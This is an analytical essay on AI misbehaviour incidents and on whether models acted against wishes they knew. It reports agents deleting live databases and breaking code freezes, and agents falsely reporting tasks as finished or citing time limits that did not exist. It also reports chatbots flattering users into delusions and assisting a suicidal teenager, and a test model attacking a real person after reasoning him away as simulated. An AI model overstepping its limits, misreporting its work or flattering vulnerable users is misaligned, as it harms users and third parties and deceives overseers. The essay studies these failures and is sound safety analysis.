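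All the reported deletions happened in full-access mode, without a sandbox (a set of restrictions that the computer enforces on the agent). By default, Codex's sandbox blocks network access and edits to files outside the current project, so it would probably have stopped an agent from wiping a whole Mac or sending Railway a delete command. The lack of reported losses inside the sandbox is good evidence that the sandbox works, but not that the model is safe, because the model could attempt the same deletions there and be blocked.

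A sandbox also interferes with useful work. An agent may need internet access to install software, for example, and users told OpenAI that they wanted to decide how much access to give. Grigorev's agent had to reach AWS to do its job. For tasks like his, backups and deletion protection outside the agent's control are more useful than a sandbox that the user has to open.

OpenAI acknowledged the GPT-5.6 deletions. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), the company's immediate measures were new standing instructions, more encouragement to use safer permission modes, and extra safeguards in the software around the model. None of these retrains the model. The engineering lead said such incidents happen "extremely rarely", but even if that is true, many people could still lose files.

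Suppose an agent destroys data in one task out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 ordinary tasks would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time, but an agent handling a million tasks a day would destroy data about 100 times a day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Tests built around known hazards find rare failures more efficiently, but only for hazards that someone has already thought of.

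## Whether the models acted against wishes they knew

A failure rate measures how often a model does the wrong thing, but not whether it could have known what people wanted. Some critics describe the delusion, suicide and database cases as a kind of disobedience, in which the models knew what people wanted and did something else. That is a more serious charge than malfunction, and if it is true, clearer instructions will not solve the problem.

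### Four conditions

For a model to have acted against a wish it knew, four things have to be true:

1. Someone had a wish about what the model should do.
2. The model had access to the wish, in its context or through its training.
3. The model could have complied.
4. It acted otherwise.

"Knew" here means only that the model had the information and could use it, for example to answer a question correctly. It does not imply that the model was conscious of anything.

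Whether a model knows a wish and can act on it depends partly on whose wish it is. A user's wish reaches the model as text in the conversation. A developer's wish reaches it mainly through training, which is less reliable because a model learns from what the training rewards, not from the developer's written rules. A relative's wish may not reach the model at all, or the model may be unable to act on it. Adam Raine's mother surely wanted to know that her son was in danger, but ChatGPT had no means of telling her.

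If an instruction appeared only in messages the software has since dropped, the model can't follow it, so the case fails the condition about access. The case is less clear if the instruction is still in the context but a hundred pages back, because the model has access to it but may give it little weight.

A mistaken belief about the facts is harder to separate from disobedience, because all four conditions can still be true. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to leave the live database alone, and the agent deletes it, believing it to be a copy. The agent had been told the programmer's wish, could have complied and acted otherwise, but it did not know that it was breaking the rule. There is usually much better evidence that a model knew a wish than that it knew its action went against that wish.

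Sometimes a user and a developer want incompatible things. A teenager who asks about suicide methods wants an answer, and OpenAI wants ChatGPT to withhold it, so ChatGPT has to go against one of them. OpenAI's rule takes precedence, so only answering is a breach.

### Four cases

The last row of the table gives the confidence in each verdict as worded.

| | Replit | PocketOS | Brooks | Raine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
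| Wish | No changes without permission | No guessing; keep the live data | An honest opinion | OpenAI: no help with suicide. Raine: that someone would stop him |
| Access | Yes, in written instructions | Yes for guessing; no published instruction about live data | Yes, he asked more than fifty times | Yes, through training and in the chat |
| Could have complied | Yes, by asking first | Yes, by reporting the problem | Probably | Yes, it had refused at other times |
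| Acted otherwise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the quoted replies |
| Verdict | Broke a known rule, perhaps without knowing that live data was at risk | Broke a known rule, probably without knowing that it was deleting live data | Went against a known request, perhaps without recognising the idea as false | Went against known wishes, with the danger plain in the conversation |
| Confidence | High | Moderate | Moderate | High |

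The Replit agent admitted disregarding a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). This confession doesn't reliably show why the agent acted, but it is decent evidence that the agent had access to the rule, because a model is unlikely to reproduce an instruction it has never seen. The agent might have looked up the rule only when Jason Lemkin questioned it, but the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records repeated instructions not to make changes, and at least one of them was probably still in the agent's context when it acted. The rule covered every change, so the agent broke it even if it believed its command was harmless.

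The PocketOS agent's explanation supports the view that the deletion was a mistake. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, summarises it as an admission that the model guessed, skipped verification and ran a destructive command unprompted. An agent can also easily break a rule against guessing without knowing it, because it may not recognise its assumption as a guess. This conclusion would change if a full log showed that the agent had identified the volume as live before deleting it.

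Allan Brooks wanted an honest verdict on the formula, and OpenAI's written rules also call for honesty, so ChatGPT had no conflict between user and developer to resolve. It may not have been able to give that verdict, because doing so required recognizing that the formula was worthless. But another chatbot recognized this without the long conversation history, and ChatGPT could at least have said that it was unable to judge.

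The evidence that ChatGPT acted against wishes it knew is strongest in Raine's case. Its refusals and hotline messages show that it had learned OpenAI's rule and could apply it. Raine had written that he wanted someone to find out and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to leave the sign he had in mind. The quotations come from his parents' lawyers, but it is hard to think of missing context that would make it acceptable to help a suicidal boy hide an injury.

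### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are best known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. In August 2025 they used the delusion cases to support a general claim about how models work. Their essay, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *AI-Induced Psychosis*, belongs to the online supplement to their book of that name. The argument runs as follows:

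1. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude readily say that it is wrong to drive people towards psychosis.
2. They can describe how to avoid doing so.
3. They do it anyway. When a conversation drifts towards grandiosity or impossible technology, they call the user brilliant and escalate.
4. They keep doing it for months after their developers try to stop them.
5. So what a model knows to be right, or to be wanted, does not reliably steer what it does.

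Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a model to a man called John. John agrees that inflaming psychosis is bad, even in people who are prone to it. He also agrees that telling someone on the edge of psychosis that he is a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe will probably inflame it. He tells his vulnerable friends this anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody should give John a great deal of power, whatever his reasons and however helpful he is to everyone else.

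The analogy is a reply to people who say the users would have fallen ill anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 3 per cent of people have a psychotic episode at some point, so coincidence could account for many cases. But John would be behaving badly even if all his friends had already been about to break down. This is a strength of the argument, because it requires evidence only of what the chatbots wrote, which the logs provide. Yudkowsky and Soares also think chatbots have made previously healthy people psychotic, but they rely on press accounts for this, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

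But the analogy makes the models sound more callous than the premises justify. Readers assume that John is the same man on Tuesday as on Monday and remembers what he agreed to. If he had flattered his friends under hypnosis, it would still be sensible to keep him away from them, but few people would call him heartless. The premises give much better reason to distrust the models than to accept any particular account of what goes on inside them.

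Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that the models have a plan to make people ill. They point out that when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it does not try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. They also write that they "would not be surprised to see the issue mostly solved eventually", but they think companies would only be treating one visible symptom, and whatever produced it would show up somewhere else.

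### Whether the knowledge was active

Chatbots condemn feeding delusions when asked about it, but it is less clear what that answer shows about a conversation in which nobody asks. The question itself puts the subject of delusions into the context. Three weeks into a conversation about a mathematical formula, the context might contain a great deal of enthusiasm and almost nothing about delusions. A model that would condemn feeding delusions may therefore fail to recognize that it is doing so.

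The chatbot that helped Brooks fits this explanation. It recognised that the formula was unsound when it saw it without the earlier conversation, but *New York Times* journalists found that it could fall into the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that a model's knowledge does not govern what it does. The finding is equally consistent with a model that fails to recognise the situation once the conversation has influenced it.

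Two tests from 2025 also suggest that recognition matters. In Tim Hua's, many of the invented users had recently gone through something like a divorce or job loss, and Claude Sonnet 4 handled them well. The same model did badly on Spiral-Bench, a set of 20-turn chats in which the invented user is more like an internet crank. Hua guesses that Claude did better with his users because they were visibly under stress. In *AI Craziness Notes*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it more likely that Claude reinforces certain kinds of idea, whereas GPT-4o reinforces any idea. Claude presumably disapproved of feeding delusions during both tests, so that can't explain the difference.

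Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, since knowledge that goes unused in the conversations where it matters is not steering the model's behaviour, which is what they set out to show. But one of their headings reads "The AI Knows Better — It Just Doesn't Care", and failing to recognise danger is different from not caring about it. Pointing out the danger, as OpenAI's notes about earlier warning signs are meant to do, should help a model that had failed to recognise it but not one that was indifferent.

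Failure to recognize the problem is also a poor explanation for some of the worst replies, because the model or the user had already named it. ChatGPT told Raine that he was describing suicidal ideation. Michael Lines wrote that he worried he was in a delusion, and GPT-4o allegedly told him it might be a divine calling.

The database cases fit the argument less well, because an agent that misjudges what its command will affect is not pursuing anything its owner would object to. When Wang and colleagues added warnings that named the hazard, all five of their models did less harm, as one would expect if the agents had the facts wrong. The PocketOS agent can fairly be criticized for carelessness, though not defiance, since anyone who cared about the owner's data would have taken the few seconds needed to check first.

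### Whether the models did what training rewarded

The history of sycophancy suggests that models largely learn what they are rewarded for, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say the root of the problem is that "you don't get what you train for". OpenAI wanted honest, helpful replies but partly rewarded replies that people liked, and it got a model that people liked. On this account, OpenAI's mistake was in choosing what to reward, and a company could fix the problem by rewarding something better.

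If that is right, it also weakens the claim that ChatGPT knew what its developer wanted. OpenAI's published rules opposed flattery, but a model that learns mainly from rewards would have learned that OpenAI wanted more of it. But in late April 2025, OpenAI added its instruction against sycophantic flattery to ChatGPT's system prompt. Much of the flattery quoted in Jacob Irwin's complaint dates from May. If OpenAI had kept the instruction, ChatGPT had a written statement of OpenAI's wish in its prompt when it told Irwin he would be a historical figure.

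Yudkowsky and Soares's side also has a good reply. Raters usually compare single replies, and very probably none of them rewarded three weeks of unbroken praise for a man who was frightened and not sleeping. The model applied a habit that raters liked in short exchanges where hardly anyone would have liked it. So the reward was wrong, and the model also extended it in a direction nobody had chosen. A better reward would correct the first mistake but might leave the second.

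### Whether the developers failed to stop it

By August 2025, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's instructions, withdrawn an update and released GPT-5, but users were still posting examples of flattery. It was fair to write then that companies had tried and failed to stop it. That claim is now much weaker, at least for OpenAI, because GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion in DelusionEval, although some other companies' models still did so often.

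The earlier failures are also weak evidence that developers can't control flattery, because OpenAI was trying to reduce it while keeping the customers who enjoyed it. The company brought GPT-4o back and promised a warmer GPT-5 because many customers missed GPT-4o's manner.

Yudkowsky and Soares conceded that they expected patches, so these improvements are consistent with their argument. But the concession also makes the argument hard to test, because a behaviour that persists counts as evidence for it and one that disappears counts as a patch. Testing it requires a prediction about what else a repaired model will do. They predict a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers suppress one kind of bad behaviour and another appears.

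The 2026 incidents with agents match that prediction, but they also fit a simpler explanation: companies gave their models new tools and harder tasks, and new uses of any technology bring new failures. Training a model on one kind of delusional conversation and testing it on other kinds would be more informative. If the improvement carried over, the training would have changed something more general than the behavior it targeted. GPT-5.4's record is mixed in this respect, since it still claimed or implied sentience, or expressed romantic interest, far more often than it endorsed a delusion.

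### An attack the model called harmful

Most of this evidence compares a model's statements in one conversation with its actions in another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has measured both from the same starting point. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer unconnected with the test. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

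Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation without access to the real internet. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

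After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 in place, it attacked in every run. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the models were asked just whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in only three models.

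This is much stronger evidence than an answer in a fresh chat, but it doesn't show that a model weighed the harm and went ahead, because the question itself introduces the subject of harm. The models' own written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

Every clearly invalid argument the researchers counted supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the task continue. Mythos 5 argued, for instance, that he must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also keep. The further the model got into the task, the more often it concluded that he was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". It falls somewhere between an innocent mistake and a knowing breach, because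 the belief is false but the pressure to finish the task seems to have helped produce it.

An explicit prohibition worked far better than evidence of harm. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 other changes, the model attacked in only three of 25 runs. That is still too many for such a plain instruction, but the result suggests that a direct order influences this model much more than a wish it has to infer from the facts. This is relevant to the case of Jer Crane, who published no instruction about his live database.

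Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. The experiments cover only cybersecurity tasks, so they are indirect evidence about how a chatbot talks to someone losing touch with reality.

### Disobedience in everyday work

Researchers discuss failures like these as problems of alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. By that definition, a model can be misaligned without a secret plan or any settled aim of its own.

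Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this sort of misalignment is common and mostly mundane. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he writes that when he gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large tasks whose results were hard to check, they often skipped the awkward parts, played down problems and reported that they had finished. One agent ran a script to set up some new machines, received error messages and told him the job was done. When he asked about it later, the agent said the script had failed.

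Greenblatt tried to stop agents from quitting early by making them write a sentence declaring that they had completed the task and every item on a checklist. They sometimes wrote it when it was false. Other agents justified stopping by citing time limits that did not exist. All four conditions seem to be met here: he had told the agents to finish, the instruction was in their context, they could have kept working, and they stopped.

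Greenblatt blames the way developers train models on work that is hard to grade. If a grader can't easily tell whether a job is complete, it will reward work that looks complete, and the model learns to make its work look that way. He thinks the behavior comes from a jumble of learned habits and the kind of self-serving reasoning that Järviniemi and colleagues found, rather than from sabotage. He suspects a similar cause when agents use passwords they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to get a difficult job done. He has seen only a little of this himself, but it closely resembles what Opus 4.6 did at PocketOS.

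A reader of the essay asked Greenblatt how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't judge it. Greenblatt admits that many of his examples could be either. His best evidence is that the models often identified a serious flaw as soon as he asked whether there was one, so they were evidently able to see it. But asking also hints that there is a flaw, and Greenblatt mentions an agent that, when told to look for issues, kept asking him where the issue was when there was none. A fair test would put the same question to agents that had done the work properly and count how many still reported a serious flaw.

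His evidence is one expert's experience, mostly of unusually hard tasks that agents carried out with little supervision, and he expects people doing ordinary programming to see fewer of these problems. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year, but thought similar ones were very likely to persist in work where even experts disagree about what is good.

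Redwood Research's essay gives Yudkowsky and Soares less support than its title suggests. Greenblatt sees a connection between an agent that exaggerates its progress and a chatbot that convinces someone he has made a great discovery. But he guesses that older models such as GPT-4o were mostly going along with the user's mood, "something like 'role playing'", and that this is largely a separate problem. He mostly blames what training rewarded, but still believes the result would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it.

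### Product and engineering failures

Many of the people involved in the database cases see them as failures of product design. Crane placed much of the blame on Railway's architecture, according to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*. In Decrypt's *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*, he also blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it makes the connections safe, and denied that this was "a story about one bad agent or one bad API".

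Replit responded similarly. Fortune (2025) reports that, besides separating the databases, the company improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. A customer who wants a freeze would then not have to rely on the agent to respect it.

With this approach, nobody has to establish what the model knew, because a deletion that the owner can undo does little damage whether the agent was mistaken, careless or disobedient. The model's behaviour still matters, because companies sell agents on the promise that they follow instructions, and an agent that ignores a plain instruction is a defective product.

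Anthropic identified two faults in its models after their cybersecurity incidents, even though it had an interest in blaming the test environment. One was "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Recklessness also describes the PocketOS deletion better than disobedience does, because an agent can be reckless without knowing what it is deleting.

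Engineering safeguards can prevent less of the harm in the chatbot cases, because it comes from the words themselves and nobody can undo a message that someone has read. The computer scientist Ben Recht has suggested ending any conversation that turns to suicide. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that most of these conversations begin with the chatbot repeatedly urging the person to get help, and that some people have been ignored by others or do not feel safe talking to them. That rule would also do nothing for someone like Brooks, who was talking about mathematics. In a conversation like his, the only protection may be a model that recognises what is happening and acts on it.
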